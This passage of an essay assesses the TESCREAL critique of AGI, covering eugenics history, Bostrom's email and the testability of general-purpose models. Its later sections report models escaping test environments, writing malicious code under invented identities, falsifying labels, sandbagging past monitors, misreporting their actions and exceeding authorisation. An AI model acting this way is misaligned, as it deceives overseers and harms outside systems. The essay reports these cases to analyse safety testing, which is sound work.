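Oxford, where Bostrom was a professor, investigated. The chair of the philosophy faculty board told students that she was "appalled and upset", according to *Nick Bostrom*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. On 10 August 2023 the university informed him that it did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist views, and that it thought his apology sincere. Bostrom made these findings public by adding extracts from them to his apology. Unlike his critics, the investigators could question him, so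 their judgement deserves some weight. But the extracts don't include what he told them about genes and group differences.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, responded faster. Hashim (2023) posted its one-paragraph statement, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, on 12 January. In it, the Centre condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and stated the movement's core belief that "all people count equally".

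Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the part about counting equally. He pointed out that effective altruists often give more weight to saving a young person than an old one, and that almost nobody gives a fish as much weight as a human. He later said that living people were "basically worth the same", because their minds differ so little, but that he knew of no core principle that would stop effective altruists from giving more or less moral consideration to people with "a substantially different cognitive makeup". Several members disagreed. One cited Jeremy Bentham's rule that each person counts for one and nobody for more than one, and another said that counting equally meant only that one person's wellbeing matters as much as anyone else's.

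In a copy of the thread, the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement has 5 points and Habryka's objection has 177. These scores don't measure users' views on race, because many people disliked the statement for reading like public relations, and the forum gives some users' votes more weight than others'. Habiba Banu's critical response to Bostrom had 231 points in the list at EA Forum's *Bostrom apology*, and titotal's had 151. The centre had drafted the statement as a quotation for journalists and had not meant to imply that Bostrom thought people counted unequally. One of its leaders later apologised for the wording.

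Habryka's remarks may matter more to the critics' case than the email does. He was discussing the subject seriously in 2023, and he based the equal worth of human beings on a fact about their minds. Many philosophers also appeal to facts about minds to explain why people matter more than fish, and Habryka reached the opposite conclusion to the eugenicists. Still, a disabled reader might reasonably want a firmer basis for equal worth than an estimate of how much minds vary.

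### "Dysgenic" pressures

A dysgenic trend makes a population's inherited traits worse, and fear of such trends lay behind many of the sterilisation and immigration laws of the last century. Six years after the email, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* listed "dysgenic pressures" among many things that might permanently ruin humanity's future. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* noted that critics had called this entry eugenicist before the email became public.

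Bostrom suggested that an advanced society may need enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to be having fewer children than others. If this continued long enough, he wrote, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He was not very worried, for three reasons. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century (the Flynn effect), though he said nobody had settled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. He expected that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence. He also thought human evolution was so slow that other developments would make the matter irrelevant first. He classed the risk as a "crunch", in which humanity survives but never develops much further, and thought crunches much less likely than sudden disasters.

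Rough arithmetic supports the last reason. Suppose that parents, counted once for each child they have, average one IQ point below the population, and that half of the variation in IQ comes from genes whose effects add up. The inherited part of the average then falls by half a point per generation, or less than two points a century if generations last thirty years. For much of the twentieth century, measured scores rose by about three points every decade.

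In Truthdig, Torres quotes Bostrom's sentences about fertility but leaves out his reasons for discounting the risk, so readers will think Bostrom was more worried than he was. But the full entry doesn't clear him altogether. He wrote that he had ranked the risks within each category roughly by probability, and he put dysgenic pressures above the possibility that people would find the necessary technology too difficult. One of his reassurances was that parents would be able to select their children's genes, which Gebru and Torres regard as eugenics in its second form.

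Torres also suspects that "in some places" had a racial meaning, because white people had lower birth rates than other groups when Bostrom was writing. Bostrom doesn't mention race in the entry. Torres has somewhat better evidence in a footnote to *Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter Bostrom and Sandberg published in 2009 (Torres dates it to 2017). The footnote states that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies and cites three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. According to Torres, one of them reports that "nonwhites average more children and lower test scores" and faults earlier studies partly for leaving out nonwhite people.

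Bostrom and Sandberg do not repeat that finding or warn of any decline. Their chapter proposes judging whether an enhancement is likely to be safe by asking why evolution has not already produced it. One possible answer is that evolution selects for having descendants, whereas people value other things as well, and the footnote gives IQ as an example. Elsewhere they list "lack of racial prejudice" among the traits that might be good for society. They were careless with the footnote's sources, but the footnote is poor evidence of a racial programme.

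### Charles Murray, Peter Singer and others

Torres says the "fingerprints" of Charles Murray, who wrote *The Bell Curve* with Richard Herrnstein, are all over the longtermist community. Torres's examples range from a citation in an academic chapter to open praise.

Sandberg and Julian Savulescu cited *The Bell Curve* for the links between IQ and poverty, crime, leaving school early and living on welfare. The book's main analysis of these outcomes used data on white Americans only, so a person could cite it without accepting anything Herrnstein and Murray wrote about race. It was still a bad choice of source. According to the foreword to Tucker's book on *The Bell Curve*, scholars had thoroughly criticised Herrnstein and Murray's work for deficient science, misrepresenting heredity and using inappropriate source material.

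Writers on enhancement could make the same point without Murray. In *Smart Policy* (2009), written for the same volume, Bostrom and Roache also argued that higher cognitive ability protects people against many misfortunes, though they called IQ an imperfect measure of it. But one of their main authorities was Linda Gottfredson, who wrote the 1994 statement defending *The Bell Curve*. The same few names recur in writing on the social effects of IQ, which is part of what the critics are complaining about.

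The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog is very popular with rationalists, went further in a leaked private email that Torres quotes. He described "human biodiversity", the idea that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons, as "probably partially correct", and asked the recipient never to tell anyone he had said so. He has also written publicly that dysgenic selection is real, though probably too slow to be a catastrophe. The email is much closer to what the critics allege than a footnote about fertility is. It also suggests that public statements may understate how many people in the community hold such views.

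The podcaster Sam Harris interviewed Murray sympathetically. Harris has said that it would be "a miracle" if every population had exactly the same average IQ, and that there is no argument for discrimination or for judging people as anything but individuals. Torres's complaint is mainly about the people around Harris. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, William MacAskill and Toby Ord all appeared on his podcast afterwards, Harris endorsed MacAskill's book, and Torres knows of no leading longtermist who objected. Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar of existential risk, urged people to listen to the interview and discover what a "wise and sane person" Murray was. Appearing on a popular podcast is weak evidence that a guest agrees with its host about genetics, though Häggström's praise is good evidence of his own opinion.

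At least one of Torres's examples undercuts their argument. In 2019 Yudkowsky posted that IQs seemed to be falling in Norway, and added that the fall appeared within families, so neither immigration nor "dysgenic reproduction" could be the cause. The reasoning is correct, because brothers have the same parents. If younger brothers score lower than older ones, the cause can't be that people with lower IQs are having more children. Yudkowsky evidently thought the eugenicists' explanation worth checking, but he was passing on evidence against it.

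The best evidence of ableism is in *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), where Helga Kuhse and Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire effective altruism, wrote that "some infants with severe disabilities should be killed". Singer argues from the child's prospects and the family's interests, and he would leave the decision to parents and doctors, unlike the officials who sterilised people for the good of the nation. Torres replies that Singer's reasons also include the burden on society. Many disabled people find the view intolerable on any grounds, because it lets others decide to end lives like theirs.

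### Speakers at a Berkeley festival

In June 2024 Manifest, a festival for people interested in prediction markets, where participants bet on future events, took place at Lighthaven, the Berkeley conference site that Habryka runs. Soon afterwards the *Guardian* published a report by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston. An attendee hostile to the report summarises it in Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024). The report alleged that Habryka's non-profit had used Sam Bankman-Fried's money to buy the site, and that conferences there had given a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists. Habryka denied that the money had paid for the site.

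Austin Chen, one of the organisers, replied to the charge about speakers in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024). He accepted that he had invited "a handful" of controversial people and listed all 57 featured speakers, including the statistician Nate Silver, the journalist Kelsey Piper and several AI safety researchers. If a handful means six, that is about one speaker in ten. Chen had chosen some 40 of about 60 special guests himself. He looked for notable people with something interesting to share, and cared less about what else they had said. Months earlier, he and his colleagues had worried that the list was too controversial. They tried to balance it with guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and he later thought he could have done more of this.

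Most of the argument that followed was about the political writer Richard Hanania. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank said he stayed away from Manifest because of people like Hanania. The forecaster first accused Hanania of ranking they/them pronouns as worse than genocide. He withdrew this and apologised after others pointed out that Hanania's essay was about why he got angrier about pronouns than about genocide, a priority Hanania himself called "deranged". But the forecaster stood by a second accusation, that Hanania had called black people animals.

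Hanania had posted the remark after Daniel Penny was arrested over the death of a black man, Jordan Neely, on the New York subway. A jury later acquitted Penny. One commenter, going by Hanania's history, took the remark to be about black people and said Hanania could easily have corrected this reading but had not. Another member contacted Hanania, who replied that "these people" meant criminals and those who make excuses for them. He said that he knew how it looked, that the arrest had made him emotional, and that he had posted without thinking. The member who had contacted him thought people should accept what a writer says he meant.

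The speaker list is better evidence of Chen's judgement than of the ticket buyers' beliefs. But the forecaster's absence shows how such judgements can change a community. Chen had feared what he called "evaporative cooling", in which edgy guests drive reasonable people away. If each year the people who mind racism most stop coming, those who remain will be more tolerant of it on average, even if nobody changes their mind. Prejudice can persist in this way without being inherited from eugenics.

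### How common are these attitudes?

Torres grants that some effective altruists and longtermists don't hold such views, but says in Truthdig that influential and respected members have expressed, promoted or at least tolerated them. The record supports this but cannot support the stronger claim that the attitudes are widespread. In a community of 10,000 people, a view would have 200 holders if 2% of members shared it and 2,000 if 20% did. A determined search through thirty years of messages could easily find twenty examples in either case.

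Surveys are better evidence of attitudes, provided they include the right questions. The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists, and in 2020 about three-quarters of the respondents were white and about seven in ten were men. The movement's make-up is a fair subject for criticism, but it doesn't show what members think of other people. Torres quotes Zoe Cremer, a critic who knows the movement well, as saying that its surveys have sometimes included a question about members' IQ. Such a question is at least direct evidence of a preoccupation with intelligence.

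A useful survey would include an established question about race and be given to both effective altruists and comparable outsiders. The US General Social Survey has long included a question on whether black Americans are worse off because most of them have less inborn ability to learn. About a quarter of white respondents said yes in 1977, and about one in ten in the mid-1990s, when Bostrom wrote his email. Today's effective altruists would best be compared with programmers and graduate students of the same age, sex and nationality who are outside the movement. Everyone would have to answer anonymously, since Alexander's email shows that people may hide such opinions.

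The charge against the leaders needs a different comparison. A researcher would have to list the leaders before looking into anyone's past, then search just as hard through the old writings of equally prominent economists or psychologists. Some of those writings would also contain discriminatory views. Two years before Bostrom's email, 52 experts signed a statement defending *The Bell Curve*, and few of them can have been extropians. *Legacies of eugenics* (Turda, 2022) describes events in 2021 and 2022 at which scholars reviewed how eugenic assumptions continue to affect the world "in ways both obvious and hidden". If such assumptions are everywhere, finding them among people who want AGI is unsurprising. That would not excuse those people, but it would leave less for their particular ancestry to explain.

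### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. "Genetic" here refers to origins, not genes. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was poor evidence for the structure, but chemists later found good evidence for it.

A post by Gebru comes close to this fallacy. When Yoshua Bengio cited Bostrom in writing about the danger of "rogue AI", she reproduced Bostrom's 1996 email and told readers to take a good look at it. Readers can check the steps of Bengio's argument for themselves, and the email has no bearing on whether it is sound. The email might matter if Bengio had asked readers to trust Bostrom's judgement on something they couldn't check, such as the probability of a catastrophe, because a person's record is relevant to how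 far others should trust them.

Gebru and Torres have a better answer in their paper, where they argue from persistence as well as origin. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they write that the thinking behind AGI has its roots in eugenics and that, "as a result", many of the same discriminatory attitudes remain. The emails and citations are evidence that the attitudes are still present, but the claim that they are present because of the eugenic roots also needs evidence of how they were passed on. Bostrom said in 1996 that he was going by what he had read, and he could have picked up his claim from the then-recent argument over *The Bell Curve* rather than from Julian Huxley or any other transhumanist.

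Torres also considers the defence that transhumanists have disowned the old prejudices. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, rejects the "racialist and classist assumptions" of the earlier eugenics. Torres answers that the record contradicts this. People can sincerely reject a prejudice and still have it, so the disavowal proves little. But it does mean that a transhumanist who makes racist claims is breaking the movement's stated principles, whereas eugenicists who made such claims in the 1920s were often following their movement's principles.

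### When ancestry is evidence

Sometimes the origin of a belief does give people a reason to doubt it. Suppose someone believes a claim only because of their upbringing, and would believe it just as firmly if it were false. Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities, gives the effect exactly:

new odds = old odds × P(belief if the claim is true) ÷ P(belief if the claim is false)

Here the two probabilities are equal, so the person's belief is no evidence for or against the claim, and the odds stay the same. A belief's bad origin removes whatever support the belief seemed to give the claim, but leaves all other evidence as strong as before.

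Ancestry therefore counts heavily against a present-day idea only if three things are true. The old content must have survived, not just the name or the institution. It must still serve the same purpose, such as justifying why some people should have fewer children or less power. And the idea must lack support from outside the tradition that produced it.

Modern statistics is a good case for this test, because its ancestry is worse than AGI's. DAIR's reading list includes an article by Aubrey Clayton on how eugenics shaped the field. Francis Galton developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity. Karl Pearson, who devised the standard formula for correlation, was the first professor of eugenics at University College London, and in 1925 he used statistics to argue against Jewish immigration. R. A. Fisher, who later held the same chair, created much of the theory of experiments and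 campaigned for sterilisation.

Researchers still calculate a correlation as Pearson did, by converting each person's scores on two measures into standard deviations from the average, multiplying each pair together and taking the mean of the results. But most people now use it for purposes other than eugenics. An auditor may well use Pearson's own method to test whether face-recognition software makes more errors on black women than chance would explain. The proofs behind the mathematics don't depend on anyone's politics, so the ancestry of correlation is no reason to give it up.

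Some statistical habits are harder to defend. Fisher suggested treating a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than one time in twenty, and whole sciences adopted this as a rule, though no theorem justifies that threshold. Pearson and Fisher wanted their conclusions about human beings to look objective, which is a reason to examine the convention more closely. But the argument against it is statistical. A laboratory that tests a hundred useless drugs this way can expect about five of them to seem to work.

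Transhumanism gets a mixed result. Its central story, in which an unfinished species takes charge of its own evolution, has changed little since Huxley. Whether that story is still used to rank people depends on the transhumanist. Someone who wants a longer life for anyone who chooses one is not ranking people. But Torres notes that MacAskill considers cloning or genetically engineering brilliant researchers to make up for a shrinking population. This revives Galton's concern with the supply of talent, although MacAskill doesn't propose to stop anyone from having children. Independent support for transhumanist goals also varies. Most people agree that health and a good memory are worth having, but fewer would agree that a posthuman life is better than a human one. Torres cites two scholars who find "tremendous" class snobbery in a utopia of Bostrom's where people listen to jazz and write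 novels instead of watching television. When a vision rests on taste like this, with little argument behind it, it is reasonable to ask whose preferences it has inherited.

Worry about AI combines a value judgement and a forecast, and ancestry affects them differently. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom assessed humanity's chances of creating "a posthuman world" and counted never creating one as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a million peaceful years of ordinary human life could be a failure. The definition of the risk still contains a transhumanist hope, and a person who doesn't share that hope has no reason to accept the definition. They could still think human extinction would be terrible, as nearly everybody does.

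The forecast is that people might build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good reached it by thinking about computers, independently of the extropians. Eugenicists used claims about intelligence to restrict what the supposedly less intelligent could do, while AI safety researchers use the forecast to argue for restrictions on machines and on the companies that make them. People can also examine its premises, such as the claim that developers cannot reliably control what goals a system will pursue, without knowing who first proposed them. The forecast therefore does not meet at least two of the conditions under which its ancestry would count against it.

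People who fear superintelligence often assume that whoever is cleverest will end up in charge. That assumption deserves suspicion because it suited European colonisers and eugenicists so well, and clever people often lose to stupid ones. But an AI system might gain power by working quickly, copying itself or running essential services, so showing that the assumption is a prejudice would weaken only one of the arguments for the forecast.

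### A genealogy of the critics

Anyone can construct a genealogy of an opponent's ideas, and an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum constructs one for Gebru and Torres. The essay, which also compared their language about millenarianism with an old theological dispute, traces their way of arguing back to Catholic and royalist Anglican writers who attacked Calvinism in the early modern period. In its account, Romantic opponents of the Enlightenment took up these ideas in the nineteenth century, and literary movements hostile to both capitalism and socialism carried them into the twentieth. The ideas moved from the right to the left after the Second World War and the upheavals of 1968, and reached their present form among the environmental and anti-globalisation activists of the 1990s. The essay gives the result its own acronym, R9PRESENTATIONALism, which stands for 23 labels.

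The first commenter asked whether the post was satire. The author meant it seriously, and replied that people can draw on a religious tradition without being aware of it. That is true, and Torres says the same about longtermists and eugenics. Another reader asked how to check the history. The author had given few sources but promised to supply them in later posts.

Even if the history is right, it does little to weaken Gebru and Torres's critique. A royalist who defended bishops against Calvinists wanted to protect an established authority, while Gebru wants to make powerful companies answer to the public, so the ideas would now serve a different purpose. She and Torres accuse a particular group of using grand stories about progress for its own ends. As one commenter pointed out, they do not reject progress in general. A Calvinist could also accept their claim that nobody can test an undefined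 system for safety, because it depends on engineering.

In a reply to a comment, the essay's author gave the best example of how little ancestry can prove. Bayes's theorem, which rationalists treat as the foundation of clear thinking, comes from two Nonconformist ministers. Thomas Bayes left the work unpublished when he died, and his friend Richard Price had it printed in 1763, partly because, according to the essay's author, Price thought it helped to prove the existence of God. Atheists use the theorem every day, and it follows in one line from the definition of conditional probability.

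## Whether a general-purpose system can be tested for safety

Part of Gebru and Torres's critique is an engineering argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. It has four steps.

1. To test a product for safety, engineers need to know what people will use it for and in what conditions.
2. AGI has no such definition, because its makers want it to do nearly anything.
3. So nobody can design tests that would show AGI to be safe.
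4. Engineers should not build what they cannot test.

The paper's abstract contains the first three steps. Gebru drew the last conclusion in a talk at Stanford, where she called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023). In the paper, as Jaiswal quotes it, she and Torres also call systems already on sale "unscoped and thus unsafe".

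AI safety researchers describe testing in much the same terms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that came out of a meeting of AI scientists, distinguishes verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means making sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A developer who has never specified what the system should do can't do either. Both sides therefore accept the first premise and disagree about the other three.

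### A mammogram reader and a chatbot

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for breast cancer in the mammograms of women aged 50 to 69, taken on two named models of scanner. A hospital can run it on 10,000 old images from women whose later health it knows. If 60 of the women had cancer and the program flags 51 of them, it finds 85% of cancers. If it also flags 497 of the 9,940 healthy women, its false-alarm rate is 5%. The hospital can compare both figures with those of its own radiologists. It also knows that it has to test again if it buys a different model of scanner or starts screening women of 40, because the figures would no longer apply.

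A chatbot has no equivalent of those 10,000 images. It may tell one person whether a chest pain can wait until Monday, another whether her landlord can evict her, and a lonely sixteen-year-old what to do about a break-up. The right answer often depends on something the person hasn't mentioned, and the harm may come only after dozens of messages.

Companies do test general-purpose models on specific tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released on 3 September, gives the model 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well a model helps clinicians. The score reflects how well the answers met the graders' criteria, with a deduction for length, so it doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The average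 answer was 3,185 characters long, which lowered the score from 68.2 to 64.7.

To test how its models handle mental health and self-harm, OpenAI simulates difficult users over long conversations. It built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The tests help compare a new model with the last one, but they do not measure how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use, which is the first thing a buyer of the mammogram program would learn.

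### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru was working on this problem before she turned to AGI. She trained as an electrical engineer, and electronic components come with a datasheet that gives their operating limits and recommended uses. In 2018 she and several colleagues proposed the same for data in "Datasheets for Datasets". The people who assemble a dataset would answer questions about why they made it, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, what it should not be used for, and who will maintain it.

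Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed in 2019, do a similar job for a trained model. A card lists the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, and gives error rates for different groups of people so that a good average can't hide a bad result for, say, dark-skinned women. Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team and hired Gebru to co-lead it. In testimony to the US Senate, Mitchell (2024) recalled that thinking ahead about a technology's risks "was difficult to incorporate into standard development practices".

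Both tools work best on something small enough to know well. If a language model learns from a billion web pages, someone reading one page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to read them all. Sampling helps with common content, but it misses rare content. If one page in a million contains instructions for making a poison, the full set holds about a thousand such pages, but a random sample of 10,000 pages has only a 1% chance of including any. An automatic filter can find them only if somebody has thought to look for them.

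The "Stochastic Parrots" paper called the result "documentation debt", and Gebru and her co-authors wanted developers to budget for documentation before they collected the data. Gebru told the journalist Julia Angwin that there was a race to build larger and larger language models "for no reason". The reason is clearer now, because larger models turned out to be far more capable, but nobody has supplied the missing documentation. OpenAI's system card, a descendant of the model card, covers dozens of tests of GPT-6 Astra. Its one sentence on the data describes them as "diverse datasets" that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information, which is not enough detail to fill in a datasheet.

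### What the "imagined system" can do

In their abstract, Gebru and Torres call AGI "an imagined system with more intelligence than anything we have ever seen". That was a fair description in April 2024, but by late 2026 general models could do much of what people had only imagined. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. Astra has helped solve long-open mathematical problems. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also writes software and operates a computer.

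Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whatever they decide, it is no longer plausible that the companies are pursuing a fantasy.

The testing problem remains as systems become more capable, and in one respect it gets worse. A clumsy system with no stated purpose can do only limited harm, but each new thing a capable one can do is another thing that somebody ought to test. A more precise definition of AGI would not solve this. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score based on ten mental abilities. In an episode that Bender and Hanna recorded about it in December 2025, Bender complained that the researchers seemed to be trying to "paper over" the objection that AGI is "unscoped technology, and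 therefore an invalid engineering goal", which she credits to Gebru, Mitchell and others.

Bender is right that the score doesn't define what a system is meant to do. A perfect score for working memory would not show whether the system should advise a diabetic on insulin. But Hendrycks and colleagues meant the score to measure capability, not to serve as a safety specification.

### Testing for dangers instead of uses

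In response to the second premise, safety researchers argue that they can test a general model without listing everything it is for. They can list some things it must not help people do, such as make a biological weapon, and test for those. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts and found strong support for testing for dangerous capabilities. All 14 women who rated these tests gave them the top mark of 2, and the 31 men averaged 1.90.

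Such tests have changed what companies do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. But a list of dangers covers only the ones somebody has foreseen, and it goes out of date quickly. OpenAI wrote most of its original framework in December 2023, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company now considers it obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

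A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and it is meant to define the scope that a general-purpose system lacks. A company might claim that its model, as sold through its own website, will not enable an amateur to shut down a hospital's network. It would then have to give evidence that the model refuses such requests, that a second program catches most of those that get through, and that staff can block a user quickly. Critics can challenge each step. The case would not cover a stolen copy run without the second program.

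Developers can therefore scope a deployment even if nobody has scoped the model, though for the most capable systems this is still largely a plan. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led project, acknowledges the "scientific immaturity" of current methods for evaluating and controlling models. It treats watertight safety cases for much more powerful systems as requiring scientific breakthroughs, and accepts that its rules would delay AGI until these happen.

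Staged release adds evidence from real use. A company gives a model to some of its own staff, then to more people, and watches for problems at each stage. This can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but it still misses rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in the first 10,000, but it would appear about 1,000 times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations daily.

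People also live with other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which nobody has tested for every use. Regulators set standards for the supply and the wiring, and manufacturers test kettles and incubators separately. By the same logic, a hospital that wanted a chatbot to sort patients would have to test it for that job. Gebru might not object, since in the Truthdig conversation she wanted existing agencies to regulate AI companies like any other corporation. The comparison fails when a company sells the general model directly to the public, because there is then no single-purpose product to test.

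### What the tests caught and missed

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in situations that tempted them to break rules. The figures are failure rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work, with default rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
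| Severe misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute makes the zero less reassuring. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise, in some cases by writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to get it accepted. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks, the reverse of OpenAI's result.

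When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. This supports the critics' first premise, because the model behaved much better once somebody defined the limits of the task. It also counts against the second, because the people who set the task supplied those limits after the designers had finished.

A test that finds no faults can also miss rare ones. If a fault never appears in n independent runs, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of the baseline version of a data-labelling task. When the prompts explained the harm false labels would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs, so its rate in that situation is probably below 0.015%. This estimate applies only to situations like those tested. It doesn't cover the different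 situations that worry the critics.

Unlike a mammogram program, a general-purpose model can also recognise when it is being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being under evaluation in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo had three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. Tests of dangerous capabilities work only if the model performs as well as it can. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

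### GPT-6.1 Astra

A failed test is easier to interpret. In September 2026, one led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform, without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint adds that the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

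By "scope" Jain meant the limits of a particular task, while Gebru and Torres mean the purpose of the whole system. Even so, the decision shows that the third premise is too strong if it means that tests of a general model are useless. OpenAI specified some behaviour it wanted, measured it and found that the model fell short. But passing a test doesn't show that a model is safe for every use. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly observed around 1970 that testing ordinary programs can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A narrow program has far fewer places to check for bugs.

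Outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's safety requirements were, because the company set them and decided what counted as meeting them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also reserved the right to adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Whether to build what nobody can fully test

The fourth premise is a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof. Applied strictly, it would rule out many things people accept. For example, hospitals hire new doctors and supervise them, even though no exam covers everything they will face. One difference is that a doctor's mistakes affect her own patients, while every copy of a model has the same faults and can repeat them in a million conversations before anyone notices.

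The premise is more persuasive when building or testing a system is itself dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September, according to Mint, an internal research model that was supposed to work offline exploited a flaw in the internet's address system during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. Both incidents happened before there was a finished product, so holding back a release would not have prevented them.

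## How the language of safety and benefit may deflect accountability

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its own safety standard, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to. Gebru and Torres think such arrangements survive partly because a company that says it is keeping AGI safe for humanity can sound as if it already answers to someone.

A company is accountable to a person or body that can demand an explanation from it and impose a consequence if the explanation is inadequate. A restaurant is accountable in this sense to a health inspector, who can look in the fridge and close the kitchen. It is not accountable to a passer-by who reads "fresh food daily" in the window, though the sign might help her sue if she eats there and falls ill.

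### Four ways of deflecting blame

People often speak of an AI system as an agent and leave out its makers. The sentence "The agents broke into Hugging Face", for example, is accurate but doesn't mention the company that made the agents. In her interview with Angwin, Gebru complained that human-sounding language lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". In a 2024 case before a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal called the airline's argument a remarkable submission and ordered it to pay.

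Safety researchers have a reason to talk about systems this way, because it helps them predict what a system will do when it meets an obstacle. People talk about dogs the same way, and someone who says that a dog bit the postman does not usually mean to excuse its owner.

Naming "humanity" as the beneficiary also means that no particular person can complain of being left out. A company that promised to benefit the translators of Lisbon would face complaints from them if it put them out of work. But a translator who has lost her job to a chatbot can't show that humanity is worse off, and it may not be.

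A company that builds something dangerous can also present itself as the one to protect everyone from it. In a conversation that Truthdig published, Gebru says that people in the TESCREAL movements want both to save humanity by building a good AGI and to protect humanity from a bad one. Her example of where this leads is OpenAI's attitude to regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to regulate powerful AI, and the following week he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the law being drafted there. He withdrew the threat two days later. Altman was not necessarily being hypocritical, since a person can want regulation and dislike a particular bill. But a company gets credit for requesting rules in general, and it can still oppose each specific rule.

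Finally, a company can choose a definition of "safety" that its product already meets. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two halves. Suppose a passage describes an old man and his grandson trying to order a taxi with a phone app, and the question is which of them struggled with the app. In one half, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "the old man" is relying on a stereotype. In the other half, the passage does contain the answer, and a model needs little more than reading comprehension to get it right. This second half is included for comparison, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind has presented scores on that half as a measure of safety.

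Nobody has to lie for this language to deflect accountability. An engineer at Google DeepMind could report a BBQ score in good faith, and Altman may sincerely believe that humanity needs OpenAI.

### OpenAI's charter and the workers in Nairobi

OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. A child whose trustee misspends an inheritance can usually sue, but humanity can't, and OpenAI's declaration doesn't appoint anyone to sue on humanity's behalf.

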